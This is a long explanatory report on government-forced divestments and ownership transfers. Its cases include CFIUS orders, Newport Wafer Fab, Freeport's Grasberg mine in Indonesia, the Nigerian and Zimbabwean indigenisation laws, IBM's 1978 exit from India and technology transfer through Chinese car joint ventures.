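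HieFo had 180 days to sell, until 1 July 2026, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026). In the meantime, it had to certify every week that it was obeying the order, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Strikes Again*.

HieFo's workforce could make this sale difficult. Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* describes how the company began as a management buyout and rehired key scientists, engineers and operators. A buyer could acquire the machines and patents but would probably need many of the same people. EMCORE, the previous owner, was not an obvious buyer because it had discontinued the business before selling it.

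It isn't publicly clear whether HieFo met the July deadline. CFIUS keeps most information about its cases confidential and can grant an extension without announcing it.

### Newport Wafer Fab

The best-known British order concerned Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, the country's largest chip factory. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, already owned 14% of it and bought the other 86% in July 2021. The British government started a review in May 2022. On 16 November it ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86%, which would have let the company keep its original stake.

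The government issued the order because it feared that Nexperia might restart work on compound semiconductors at the site, which could undermine British capabilities. Compound semiconductors are materials made of two or more elements, such as indium phosphide, and have military uses. The government also feared that the factory's location, near other chip companies and research centres in South Wales, could give Nexperia access to their expertise. Nexperia, which had offered safeguards, objected that the order put about 500 jobs at risk and asked the High Court to review the decision.

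In November 2023 Nexperia agreed to sell the whole factory to Vishay Intertechnology, an American chipmaker, for $177 million in cash. The sale closed on 5 March 2024, before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful. The published notice gave the deadline only as a "specified period", so outsiders can't tell whether Nexperia met it.

### Why some sales finish

The table adds Upp, the British broadband company that LetterOne had to sell.

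| Asset | Date of law or order | Time allowed | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's American business | 24 April 2024 | 270 days | 638 days | Closed, with the algorithm licensed and advertising left with ByteDance |
| Jupiter Systems | 8 July 2025 | 120 days, extended to 210 | Unsold after 397 days | Receiver in control since day 322 |
| HieFo's chip business | 2 January 2026 | 180 days | Not public | Not public |
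| Newport Wafer Fab | 16 November 2022 | Not public | 475 days | Nexperia sold the whole factory |
| Upp | December 2022 | Not public | About nine months | LetterOne sold the whole company |

A severe penalty does not seem to be enough. The TikTok law carried the largest potential fines, which were credible enough that Apple and Google removed the app, but ByteDance still let the deadline pass. It may have expected Trump to be lenient, since he had asked the Supreme Court in December 2024 to delay the law, so the case doesn't show what ByteDance would have done if it had fully believed the threat. Suirui had less reason to expect leniency, because the government was suing it, but it did not sell either. In Britain, disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and companies can be fined up to 5% of their worldwide turnover. These penalties may help explain why Nexperia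 and LetterOne sold while still fighting in court.

A sale can also fail when there are willing buyers. Several groups wanted TikTok in early 2025, and one, led by the businessman Frank McCourt, offered to buy it without the algorithm. ByteDance would not sell on those terms, and it also needed China's permission to export the algorithm. Finding a buyer is probably harder for Jupiter, which has about 30 employees, little cash and an owner in a legal fight with the government.

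How easily the asset can be separated from its owner explains more of the difference. The Newport factory and Upp's network had their own sites, staff and equipment, so a new owner could run them without the old one. TikTok's algorithm came from ByteDance, which used related technology in its other products. Jupiter became harder to separate after Suirui bought it, because Jupiter hired more staff in China and bought more parts there. Trump's order required Suirui to give up its interests in operations that Asian affiliates had added since the purchase.

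In 2019 the Chinese games company Kunlun agreed with CFIUS to sell the dating app Grindr by 30 June 2020, and it completed the sale that month. Like TikTok, Grindr had sensitive data about Americans, a Chinese owner and interested buyers. But unlike TikTok, Grindr was an American company that its Chinese owner had bought only a few years earlier, and its software did not depend on the owner's.

This comparison doesn't prove that separability was decisive. China added recommendation technology to its export controls in August 2020, two months after the Grindr sale, so Kunlun did not face the restriction that later delayed TikTok's sale. An asset that is easy to separate also attracts more buyers, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of separability from that of buyer demand. TikTok's deal closed only after both governments accepted terms that left ByteDance with the parts hardest to separate.

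## Who buys, at what price, and who ends up in charge

In 2018 Indonesia paid about $3.85 billion for a majority of the company that owns the country's largest copper and gold mine. The American minority shareholder still runs the mine. The old owner can keep much of its control after a sale if the buyer has little money or few votes, as is the case in many transfers with a deadline.

### Four ways to set a price

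Book value is what the owner spent on an asset, minus depreciation for age and wear. Replacement cost is what the same equipment would cost at today's prices, minus wear. Neither includes ore in the ground or the company's customers. Discounted future profit is the profit the asset is expected to earn, converted to its value today. In an auction, the bidders set the price.

Suppose a mine cost $400 million ten years ago and will earn $80 million a year after tax for another ten years. Its equipment is halfway through its useful life, and equipment prices have risen 40% since the owner bought it. Two domestic companies want the 51% stake the owner must sell. One needs a 15% return on its money and the other needs 20%.

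| Method | Whole mine | 51% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $200 million | $102 million |
| Replacement cost | $280 million | $143 million |
| Auction with both bidders | $335 million | $171 million |
| Future profit, discounted at 10% | $492 million | $251 million |

The higher bidder could pay up to $205 million, but it only has to outbid its rival, which drops out at $171 million. If the rival doesn't bid, the stake sells for the minimum price the rules allow. Discounted profit is the only method meant to cover everything the owner loses, but it relies on forecasts, including the price of copper. Even with the same forecasts, raising the discount rate from 10% to 15% lowers the value of the stake by $46 million. Book value is easier to check, and governments often prefer it because it is low for old assets, as it was for the Gulf's oil wells.

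Manley and Bria (2017), in *Developing a Strong Mining Divestment Rule in Indonesia*, modelled a typical Indonesian copper mine whose owner has to sell 20% after five years of production. The rules at the time called the price "fair market value" but left out the mine's reserves, so the result was close to replacement cost. The owner would receive $31 million for shares worth $74 million based on future income. After selling 51%, its annual return on the whole project would have fallen from 12.5% to 9%. The current rules count future profits, but only until the licence expires.

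Manley and Bria also point out that mining companies need large profits from good mines to pay for exploration that finds nothing. Under a divestment rule, domestic buyers get shares in the successful mines without helping to pay for the failed exploration.

### Forced sellers and buyers without money

A forced seller usually gets a lower price because bidders know it has to sell, as LetterOne argued about Upp. Bidders can wait until the deadline is close and then make a low offer. The law often also excludes foreign bidders, who may have the most money. These constraints may be one reason for the low valuation of TikTok's American business.

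A minority stake is also worth less than its share of the company if the controlling shareholder can first take profits out through fees or, as Manley and Bria note, interest on loans from an affiliate.

Domestic buyers may not have enough capital to buy even at a low price. In the years before 2017, domestic investors supplied only about a quarter of the nearly $180 billion invested in Indonesia each year. To buy majority stakes in the country's mines, they would have had to sell other assets, borrow abroad or rely on the state.

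A buyer that borrows the full price can end up with very little. Suppose a company borrows at 10% interest over ten years to buy the 51% stake above, which brings it $40.8 million a year in profits. If it pays $251 million, its loan payments are also $40.8 million a year, and the mine is empty by the time the loan is repaid. If it pays book value, the payments are $16.6 million a year and it keeps about $24 million. A buyer with no money of its own therefore profits only if the price is below the stake's value, the loan is cheap or the mine does better than expected.

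In 2009, three local governments in Indonesia formed a joint company with a private investor, and the company bought 24% of a copper and gold mine controlled by the American company Newmont. The local governments' share of the mine was 6%. The private investor's parent company borrowed $300 million from Credit Suisse to pay for the shares and used the dividends to repay the loan. By 2014 the mine had paid $35.75 million in dividends on the stake, but the local governments had received nothing.

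Buyers who can't get a bank loan may borrow the purchase money from the seller and pledge the shares as security. The seller then gets much of the dividend income back as loan payments and can reclaim the shares if the buyers default. Indonesia bans such loans.

Some owners use a nominal owner, or "front". The front's name is on the share register, but a private agreement gives the old owner the votes and most of the profits, and the front receives a fee. A front with no capital has little to lose unless the authorities find out.

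### Freeport's first promise to sell 51%

The American mining company Freeport-McMoRan signed its first contract with Indonesia in 1967. It works through a local company, PT Freeport Indonesia, whose main asset is the Grasberg mine in Papua. In 1991 Freeport got a new contract that ran until 2021. According to The Jakarta Post's *Freeport divestment deal anchors Indonesia-US tariff negotiations* (2026), Freeport promised in return to sell 10% of the local company by 2001 and 51% by 2011. Busch's *Can Indonesia take on Freeport?* describes a more flexible duty to sell at least 45%, or 51% if the company did not list enough shares on Indonesia's young stock exchange.

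The first 10% went to Indocopper Investama, a company in which the businessman Aburizal Bakrie held 49%. Busch writes that Freeport underwrote the Bakrie group's purchase and bought half of the stake back a year later at the same price. Freeport therefore carried much of the financial risk of a sale that was supposed to create independent domestic owners. According to The Jakarta Post, a company linked to a foundation that President Suharto controlled later acquired Bakrie's holding.

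The remaining sales never became compulsory, because the government allowed full foreign ownership in 1994 and Freeport's 1991 contract let it benefit from any later law that was more favourable. The contract also protected Freeport from stricter rules.

### The dispute of 2017

A 2009 mining law required companies to exchange their old contracts for licences. Freeport's contract fixed its terms, whereas a licence would be subject to regulations that the government could change. A 2014 version of the divestment rule limited the required sale to 30% for underground mines, which suited Freeport, but in January 2017 a new regulation required every holder of a special mining licence to sell 51%.

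Freeport gave notice that it might go to international arbitration. Busch, in *The price of Indonesia's economic nationalism*, notes that it had by then accepted most of the government's other demands, including higher royalties and a new smelter. He thought Indonesia should have kept negotiating for higher payments instead of demanding the shares. That would have suited a government that only wanted revenue, but many Indonesian politicians remembered the broken promise of 1991.

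The two sides also disagreed about the price. In early 2016 Freeport offered the government 10.64% of the company for $1.7 billion. Officials valued the same shares at $630 million, based on replacement cost. Freeport's price implied that the whole company was worth about $16 billion, while the officials' valuation implied about $6 billion. Freeport wanted the price to include profits up to 2041, although its contract ended in 2021. Officials argued that the state should not have to pay for ore it already owned.

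Both sides had strong reasons to settle. Grasberg provided 47% of Freeport's operating income in 2017, according to *Freeport, Rio formally yield control of giant Grasberg mine to Indonesia*, a 2018 news report. Without an extension, the company would lose the mine in four years. The government faced a large arbitration claim and the difficult job of running the mine without Freeport. In August 2017 Freeport agreed in principle to a 51% Indonesian holding in return for a new licence.

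### How 9.36% became 51.23%

The purchase closed on 21 December 2018. According to Freeport-McMoRan, the state-owned company Inalum paid $3.5 billion to the mining company Rio Tinto and $350 million to Freeport. Rio Tinto held no shares in PT Freeport Indonesia, but a joint venture entitled it to a share of the mine's output. Inalum bought that right and exchanged it for new shares equal to 40% of the enlarged company, which reduced the other shareholders' percentages by two-fifths.

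| Holding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Freeport's direct stake | 81.28% | 48.77% |
| Indocopper, which Freeport sold to Inalum | 9.36% | 5.62% |
| The Indonesian state's existing stake | 9.36% | 5.62% |
| New shares in exchange for Rio Tinto's rights | None | 40% |
| Total in Indonesian hands | 9.36% | 51.23% |

Freeport lost its majority without selling any of its direct stake. It told investors that its share of the mine's future cash flow, plus the sale proceeds, would be comparable to what it had expected under the old arrangements. The parties also kept the old division of revenue for four years, so Freeport's economic interest stayed at about 81% through 2022, even though Indonesia held a majority of the shares.

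Inalum paid $3.85 billion for about 45.6% of the enlarged company, which implies a total value of $8.4 billion. The 2018 news report put the mine's reserves at about $14 billion, without explaining the calculation. The price was also far below Freeport's own 2016 valuation, which did not even include Rio Tinto's rights. The price seems to have been good for Indonesia, but Freeport gave up little of its income and got 20 more years at the mine.

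Inalum raised the money by selling $4 billion of bonds to international investors. Indonesia acquired the shares but took on a large foreign debt. Manley and Bria had warned that buyers under the rule might have to take on such debt.

Papua was to have 10% of the company. Setkab's *Freeport Divestment Finalized, Special Mining Business Licence Replaces Contract of Work* (2018), a notice from Indonesia's cabinet secretariat, explains that Inalum would lend $819 million to companies owned by the provincial government. The loan was secured on their shares, and they would repay it from dividends. The companies were supposed to receive some cash while they repaid the loan, unlike the local governments that had bought into Newmont's mine.

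The new licence gave PT Freeport Indonesia mining rights until 2031, and until 2041 if it built a smelter and met its tax obligations. The smelter cost $4.5 billion, which was part of the price of the extension. Freeport's chief executive acknowledged that the smelter adds no revenue but is tied to the security of the mining licence, as Pratiwi reported in *Freeport Rogoh US$4,5 Miliar Bangun Smelter, CEO Akui Tak Tambah Pendapatan Perusahaan* (2026).

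### Who runs Grasberg

PT Freeport Indonesia's *Shareholders Agreement* (2018), signed on the day the sale closed, provides that Freeport "will continue to manage the operations". Its other terms make it very hard for the majority shareholder to change that.

Inalum's side holds 51% of the shares, each with one vote, but most shareholder decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and dismissing a director takes 75%. Each side names three of the six commissioners, who supervise the company, and their chair has no casting vote. A committee split equally between the two sides selects the directors, who manage the company. If the committee can't agree, each side names three directors.

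The operating committee is the exception to this even split. Freeport appoints three of its five members, and the committee decides by simple majority. It drafts the annual plan, oversees daily operations and chooses the key operating staff.

Inalum can veto certain decisions, including changes to the mining licence, acquisitions or sales above $250 million, and large departures from the long-term investment plan. After an initial period, a departure counts as large if, for example, it would cut the mine's value by at least 10%. If the shareholders or commissioners deadlock over an annual plan and the two chief executives can't resolve it within 30 days, the operating committee's version prevails, provided it follows the law and company policy and stays close enough to the long-term plan.

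The state can therefore stop Freeport from making some major changes, but it can't order a change that Freeport opposes. The veto is still valuable because a 9.36% shareholder could not normally block a large acquisition or a sale of the company. The agreement also protects dividends from being withheld.

Freeport kept operational control, according to later sources. Indonesia Business Post (2024) reported that Freeport also managed the finances, while the state company handled administration and government relations and monitored the accounts. PT Freeport Indonesia (2026) told bondholders in November 2026 that Freeport-McMoRan still managed the mining operations.

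### Another 12%, in 2041

In October 2025 Indonesia's investment minister, Rosan Roeslani, announced that Freeport would hand over another 12% stake to Indonesia. Fajriadi (2025), in *Freeport-McMoRan agrees to divest 12% stake to Indonesia at zero cost*, quotes him as saying, "So, we don't pay." The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 February 2026.

The transfer would take place in 2041. According to Freeport-McMoRan's *FCX Announces Agreement for Life of Resource Extension of Operating Rights*, the new owner would pay nothing for the shares but reimburse part of the book value of investments that remain useful after that year. Freeport would keep its present stake through 2041 and hold about 37% from 2042. In return for the transfer, it could mine for as long as the ore lasts.

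Calling the shares free is misleading. Freeport's current mining rights end by 2041 unless they are extended, and it is offering 12% of the company to keep 37% of a business it might otherwise lose.

The extra shares would not give Indonesia control either, because the memorandum keeps the existing shareholder agreement for the life of the mine. Indonesia would hold about 63% of the votes, short of the two-thirds needed for an ordinary decision, and Freeport would keep its majority on the operating committee.

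The deal was not final by early December 2026. In June, Republika's *Divestasi Tambahan 12 Persen Saham Freeport Masih Berproses di Pemerintah* (2026) reported that the government had drafted the contract extension but was still working on it. The extension depends on an amended licence. In September, according to Novalius's *Tambah Saham Freeport Jadi 63 Persen, DPR Minta MIND ID Transparan* (2026), members of parliament asked the state mining company, now called MIND ID, to be open and careful about the plan.

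### Nigeria's decrees

Indonesia negotiated with one company over one mine, while Nigeria's military government tried to transfer thousands of businesses at once through the Nigerian Enterprises Promotion Decrees of 1972 and 1977.

| Decree and deadline | Businesses covered | Required Nigerian share |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, by March 1974 | 22 activities, such as bakeries, laundries and advertising | 100% |
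| 1972, by March 1974 | 33 activities, such as construction and department stores | 40% for larger companies, with smaller ones closed to foreigners |
| 1977, by December 1978 | 40 activities | 100% |
| 1977, by December 1978 | 57 activities, including banking | 60% |
| 1977, by December 1978 | 39 activities, mostly more complex manufacturing | 40% |

A government body, the Capital Issues Commission, set the price of shares that companies sold to the public. It generally set low prices, and investors applied for far more shares than were available. Many foreign owners preferred private sales, in which they could choose their new partners.

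Low prices helped Nigerians who already had money or could borrow it. The government set up a bank to finance purchases and pressed commercial banks to lend, but the loans tended to go to established traders, senior officials and other well-connected people, especially around Lagos. The government acknowledged that the first decree had concentrated ownership in a few hands. The second decree generally limited an individual to 5% of a company or 50,000 naira worth of shares, whichever was higher, and set some shares aside for employees.

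Spreading the shares more fairly made it harder for Nigerians to take control, since at least nine holders of 5% had to vote together to outvote a foreign owner with 40%. Thomas Biersteker, an American political scientist, found that some foreign companies responded to the decrees by deliberately selling their shares to many small investors. Others signed technical or management agreements with the foreign parent, or split a business in two so that one part qualified for a lower Nigerian share. Many remained in charge after giving up their majority.

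Fronting was more tempting in the small trades that the decrees reserved entirely for Nigerians, because a foreign shopkeeper could not keep even a minority stake. A Nigerian would register as the owner while the foreigner went on running the shop. The 1977 decree made this a crime, but nobody knows how common it was, since a successful front has the same paperwork as a real owner. Nigeria relaxed the rules in 1989 and repealed them in 1995.

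### Zimbabwe's 51% law

Zimbabwe's Indigenisation and Economic Empowerment Act, in force from 2008, called for "indigenous Zimbabweans" to own at least 51% of businesses. The term covered people who had suffered racial discrimination before independence in 1980, and their descendants, so the law applied to white Zimbabwean owners as well as foreigners. Regulations issued in 2010 gave companies with assets of at least $500,000 five years to comply. A year later the government shortened the deadline for mining companies to about six months and applied it to practically all of them, however small.

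The price was again a problem. The mining rules said that valuations should take account of the state's ownership of the minerals, and some officials believed the ore counted as the state's payment for the shares. In January 2013 Zimplats, the country's largest platinum producer, agreed to sell 51% of its local business for $971 million and to lend the buyers the money at 10% interest, or about $97 million in the first year. President Robert Mugabe objected to paying for the shares at all, and the sale never closed.

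The Canadian company Caledonia did complete a smaller transfer, giving up 51% of its Blanket gold mine in 2012. It donated 10% to a local community trust and sold the other 41% for about $30 million. It lent the buyers the purchase money, took most of their dividends as repayment and continued to manage the mine. After the government relaxed the law, Caledonia bought back 15% from one buyer and regained its majority.

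Many companies in Zimbabwe submitted plans, but few large foreign ones had transferred 51% by the 2015 deadline. In March 2016 the government threatened to cancel the licences of companies that had not complied. The following month Mugabe softened the policy by letting existing mining companies count money they spent in the country toward compliance. In 2018, after Mugabe's fall, a new government limited the 51% rule to diamonds and platinum. It later dropped the rule for those two minerals as well, but kept some small trades reserved for citizens.

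### Designs that moved control

The table sorts the transfers by what the new owners gained.

| Transfer | What domestic owners gained | Who ran the business afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasberg, 2018 | Dividends and a veto over major changes | Freeport |
| Newmont's mine, 24% stake in 2009 | Shares whose dividends went to repay a loan | Newmont |
| Nigerian companies that sold to many small investors | Dividends, from shares bought cheaply | Often the foreign owner |
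| Nigerian shops with fronts | A name on the register and a fee | The foreign owner |
| Blanket, 2012 | Shares, with most dividends repaying the seller | Caledonia |
| Newmont's mine, sale of the majority in 2016 | The votes and the management | The Indonesian buyer |

Newmont's mine is the most useful comparison because two sales of shares in it had different results. The sale of a 24% stake in 2009 left the foreign owners in charge. In 2016 they sold their majority to Amman Mineral, an Indonesian company, which took over the mine. It had enough votes to act alone and did not need Newmont to stay as manager. Vishay similarly gained control of the Newport chip factory by buying all of it.

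These cases also suggest that a government may sometimes do better to ask for control over management than for a larger shareholding. At Grasberg, a right to appoint most of the operating committee would give Indonesia more control than the extra 12%. The Andean code addressed the problem of ownership without control by testing who managed a company. But a government that insists on running the business needs people who can run it, and it may not have them when the shares change hands.

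## Whether technology and skill move with the shares

Buying most of a company's shares doesn't give the buyers the skill to run it. Even a capable partner can co-own a factory for years and learn little from it. General Motors and Toyota opened a joint car plant in California in 1984, and GM's executives tried to spread Toyota's production methods to their other American plants. After more than two decades, that effort had largely failed, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023).

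Shareholders indirectly own a company's machines, buildings and patents, but not what its engineers have learned from years of fixing faults, and the engineers can resign. Suppliers also have knowledge, such as how to make a part to the required precision. The next generation of products is often still in the parent's research laboratory abroad, where the host government has no authority.

At Orlan Sensors, the fictional company whose domestic owners hold 51%, the sensor designs stay in the parent's laboratory. Suppose the laboratory's improvements cut the cost of making a sensor by 15% a year, and the parent stops sharing them when it loses its majority. After four years, a rival with the newest designs can make a sensor at about half Orlan's cost, and Orlan's factory can no longer compete, even though the domestic owners have all the shares the law promised them.

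### What contracts can transfer

Governments and buyers try to obtain the missing knowledge through contracts. A licence lets the company use patents, designs or software, usually for a fee. Its value depends on whether it covers later improvements, whether the company may export what it makes and whether the parent can cancel it. Patents also leave out much of what the company needs to know to run a factory, such as the best machine settings and the usual causes of a bad batch.

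Training and staff transfers can supply some of that practical skill. The parent sends engineers to the factory for a year or two, and local engineers spend time in the parent's plants abroad. A contract can specify how many people go and for how long, but what they learn is hard to measure. An owner about to lose its majority also has little reason to send its best people to train a future competitor.

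For software, the buyer needs the source code (the version that programmers write and can change) and the tools and tests that go with it. Some contracts leave a copy with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The copy is of little use without programmers who understand it. TikTok's American venture, for example, needs skilled engineers of its own even though it has a licence to ByteDance's algorithm.

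Host countries may also require foreign companies to do research locally, which trains people who may later work for domestic companies. But a parent company can meet this requirement by having its local laboratory adapt existing products to local tastes, while keeping the advanced work in its home country.

### India's 40% limit and IBM

India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973, in force from January 1974, limited foreign ownership partly according to a company's technology. *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) describes four limits. Foreigners could own up to 40% of a trading company or a manufacturer with simple technology, 51% of a company that combined advanced technology with trading, 74% of one that specialised in advanced technology, and 100% of one that only exported. A foreign owner could therefore keep more shares by bringing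 in more advanced technology.

IBM had about 70% of India's office machine market in the early 1970s, but it did little advanced work there. It imported used IBM 1401 computers, a design from about 1960, reconditioned them in Bombay and rented them out at its standard worldwide rates. India's central bank decided that IBM had to reduce its holding to 40%.

Officials also objected to the "headquarters expenses" that the Indian subsidiary paid its parent, partly for research. IBM said these payments gave the subsidiary the right to sell any new IBM product. The government argued that India got no benefit from the research, since the products IBM supplied were old.

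India had asked IBM to share ownership in 1966 and 1968 but let it keep all its shares after it threatened to leave. When the government tried again in 1973–74, IBM offered to manufacture more for export and help with India's own computing programmes if it could remain the sole owner. In April 1976 it proposed splitting the business into two companies. Indians would own 60% of the one that ran its four data centres, while IBM would own all of the one that supplied computers and services and handled exports.

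The government refused to make an exception. IBM decided in November 1977 to leave, and it stopped operating in India on 28 May 1978.

IBM had little to lose in the short term, because India provided only 0.07% of its net income. It had more to fear from setting a precedent, because Nigeria was also demanding a share of IBM's local subsidiary and Indonesia wanted control over IBM's marketing there.

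Some of IBM's skill stayed in India with its employees. About 200 of them set up a company that bought IBM's data centres and punched-card factory. A state-owned company, Computer Maintenance Corporation, bought IBM's spare parts and test equipment and took over maintaining its machines. Neither purchase gave India access to IBM's research.

Two of IBM's rivals accepted India's terms. Britain's ICL already had a manufacturing company that was 40% Indian-owned, but ICL's separate sales company made all the manufacturer's decisions. Under government pressure, ICL merged the two and reduced its own stake to 40%. The American company Burroughs had wanted a wholly owned subsidiary, but in 1977 it agreed to a joint venture with India's Tata group.

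The American political scientist Joseph Grieco used this history to test two theories in his 1982 article *Between dependency and autonomy*. Dependency theory held that poorer countries would stay dependent on multinational companies, while the "bargaining school" held that they could win better terms as their skills and alternatives improved. Grieco concluded that the bargaining school explained India's experience better.

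India's alternatives improved because European and Japanese companies began to compete with American ones and smaller computers became available. Indian engineers could also design a computer around components imported from companies that didn't make computers themselves. Kobrin had found that bargaining power in manufacturing did not inherently shift toward host countries over time, but in Indian computing it did, largely because the technology changed.

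### What India gained and lost

The table uses Grieco's figures, as reprinted by Negandhi and Palia. The shares are of newly installed computers. The last row gives the average time between a foreign model's launch in the United States and its arrival in India.

| | 1960–66 | 1967–72 | 1973–77 | 1978–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 74% | 73% | 3% | None |
| ICL | 5% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| ECIL, owned by the Indian state | None | 3% | 40% | 10% |
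| Four newer Indian companies | None | None | None | 77% |
| Other suppliers | 21% | 12% | 47% | 11% |
| Average delay for foreign models | 4.4 years | 8.3 years | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |

IBM's share of new installations had collapsed before it left India, so its departure can't explain most of the change. The count also gives small and large computers equal weight. Indian companies installed several hundred machines in 1978–80, more than all suppliers together had in the previous 18 years, but many were much smaller than IBM's.

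The shorter delay mainly shows that India was importing newer computers, because it was measured on foreign models. Negandhi and Palia instead take it as a sign that Indian companies were catching up technologically. The figures also suggest that foreign ownership didn't guarantee modern equipment, since the delay was longest in 1967–72, when IBM controlled nearly three quarters of the market and was supplying reconditioned machines.

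Another measure is the cost of computer memory, which was 93 cents per bit for the IBM 1401 and 21 cents for the IBM 360/40, a 1965 design that IBM had hoped to introduce in India. ECIL's TDC-316 of 1975 brought it down to 14 cents, and an Indian private company reached 6 cents in 1978. This was progress for Indian buyers, but memory was becoming cheaper everywhere. A fairer test would compare the Indian machine of 1978 with foreign machines of the same year.

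The cost to Indian customers is harder to measure. *The Country That Exported Code But Imported Computers*, a blog post by amrithk, says it was obvious by 1976 that ECIL could not deliver advanced computers on time or at competitive prices. The post isn't strong evidence, because it wrongly lists ICL among the companies that left India. Measuring the cost fully would require the prices that Indian banks, railways and universities paid, and the value of the work they could not do without larger machines.

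In November 1984 the Indian government made computers easier to import, and IBM soon won contracts with the railways and the oil and gas industry. In 1992 IBM returned as a manufacturer through a joint venture with Tata, accepting the kind of shared ownership it had refused in 1977.

Mistree (2019) links the growth of India's software industry to the policy changes of the 1980s, and the industry's exports grew by about 33% a year from 1990, long after IBM had left. People sometimes credit IBM's departure with creating the industry. Former IBM staff and the need to maintain machines from many suppliers probably did help, but India already had capable computer engineers before the ownership dispute. MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn't* describes TIFRAC, an early Indian computer that became obsolete almost as soon as its builders finished it, because the country could not afford to import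 more memory.

### China's joint-venture rules

China made foreign carmakers share ownership from the start in return for permission to build and sell cars there. The policy set no deadline for them to sell their shares, but it has produced much better data than timed transfers have on whether knowledge moves with ownership.

In China's early car joint ventures, the Chinese partners owned half or more of the shares but learned little about designing a car. The first venture, between American Motors and a Beijing company in 1983, was 69% Chinese-owned, and Volkswagen formed another in 1984 with a 50% stake. The appendix to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, the 2025 version of Bai and colleagues' study, explains that these ventures mostly assembled imported kits of parts. Tariffs on finished cars were about 200%, so foreign companies could profit from selling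 kits for outdated models.

In 1994 the Chinese government banned kit assembly, required joint ventures to set up research centres and encouraged them to use local parts. It also capped foreign ownership at 50%. The cap was higher than the stake American Motors had held, so the policy left room for larger foreign stakes and relied on changing what the ventures did.

China promised the WTO in 2001 that it would not demand technology transfer, but it still required joint ownership for carmakers, and negotiations over technology continued in private.

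### How much technology China obtained

In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) used a model of the world economy to study the exchange of technology for market access. In the model, companies invest in knowledge they can use in many countries at once, such as a car design. To produce in China, a company has to give a Chinese partner part of the rights to that knowledge. The economists used actual investment flows to estimate how much technology China must have demanded.

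By one estimate, Chinese companies had obtained more than half of their technology from foreign companies by 2010. China's policy of requiring technology transfers benefited China overall and hurt the countries investing there. It also reduced the stock of knowledge in advanced countries by about 5%, because companies expected to earn less from new inventions.

China's policy could affect research elsewhere because of the country's size. Suppose a company earns 1% of its profits in a country that takes half of them by demanding technology. The company loses only 0.5% of its total profit, so it has little reason to change its research budget. If the country provides 30% of its profits, the loss is 15%. Chinese buyers bought more than 30% of the vehicles GM sold worldwide in 2014.

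Patents provided evidence about the terms of these deals. Holmes and Prescott's research summary *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (2015) reports that Chinese and foreign companies sometimes owned a Chinese patent jointly. In virtually every such case, either the patent had no foreign counterpart or the counterpart did not name the Chinese company. The Chinese partner had rights in China but could not use them to compete in the foreign company's home market. This limit made the exchange much easier for foreign companies to accept.

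The "more than half" figure is the model's estimate, not a count of technologies. If foreign investment in China was low for reasons the model leaves out, such as bureaucracy, the estimate could overstate the role of technology demands. The model also assumes the transferred technology never leaves China, although the economists acknowledge that some will leak to other countries.

*International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) uses official records covering China's international joint ventures from 1998 to 2007. Foreign investors tended to choose Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies. The paper compares these partners with similar companies that had no joint venture, using measures such as patents and productivity. It finds gains in both the ventures and their Chinese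 parent companies.

Other companies in the same industries benefited too, perhaps twice as much as they did from wholly foreign-owned businesses. But foreign investors may have chosen partners for qualities that the records don't show, and those partners might have improved anyway. Patent counts also miss practical skills and give minor inventions the same weight as major ones.

### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

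Bai and colleagues asked whether the Chinese partners of foreign carmakers improved their own brands more than other Chinese carmakers did. They used surveys of car owners that J.D. Power, a market research company, ran from 2001 to 2014. The surveys covered nearly every car model made in China and rated 19 aspects of quality, based on faults and owners' satisfaction.

A simple before-and-after comparison was impossible because the Chinese partners had made hardly any cars of their own before the joint ventures. All of them were also state-owned, so they may have differed from other carmakers in ways unrelated to their partnerships.

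The economists instead compared each car's relative strengths. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW makes fuel-efficient ones. If Brilliance's own cars are also relatively strong in their engines, and FAW's in fuel economy, then Brilliance and FAW probably learned from their foreign partners. Comparing strengths within a car removes the effect of its overall quality, which might have influenced the choice of partner.

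Chinese carmakers tended to be slightly stronger in the areas where their joint ventures were strong. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than those of other Chinese carmakers. This similarity was about 17% as strong as that between two models from the same joint venture.

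Several checks support the idea that the companies learned from each other. The similarity appeared only in partnerships formed before 2000, when foreign carmakers could hardly have predicted what their Chinese partners would be good at. It was clearest after the partners had worked together for more than ten years, and it persisted when the joint venture and its partner had factories in different provinces.

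Formal technology deals can't explain much of the effect. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving Chinese carmakers, only 27 came from joint ventures. Employees changing jobs seem to have mattered more. In a sample of LinkedIn users, 27% of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker went to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9% expected by chance. The economists estimate that these moves account for 34% of the effect and shared suppliers for 14%. Both figures are only suggestive, because companies with closer ties may exchange both workers and ideas for other reasons.

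The effect on overall quality was modest. Defects in the Chinese partners' own cars fell from 498 per 100 vehicles in 2001 to 123 in 2014. Joint-venture cars averaged 179 defects over the period, 319 fewer than the partners' cars had in 2001. Multiplying that gap by 0.098 gives about 31 fewer defects, or 8.3% of the total improvement. This assumes that the partners learned general quality at the same rate as they learned particular strengths.

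Chinese carmakers without foreign partners also cut their defects, from 348 per 100 vehicles in 2001–03 to 133 in 2014. They may have learned from foreign companies too, by hiring their workers or using the same suppliers. The 8.3% estimate excludes these industry-wide benefits and any reduction in production costs. It therefore measures only the extra gain from being a partner, which is smaller than the total benefit of having foreign carmakers in China.

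This also explains much of the apparent conflict with the model's figure of "more than half". That figure includes the rights Chinese companies received to technology used inside joint ventures, even if the companies never used it in their own cars.

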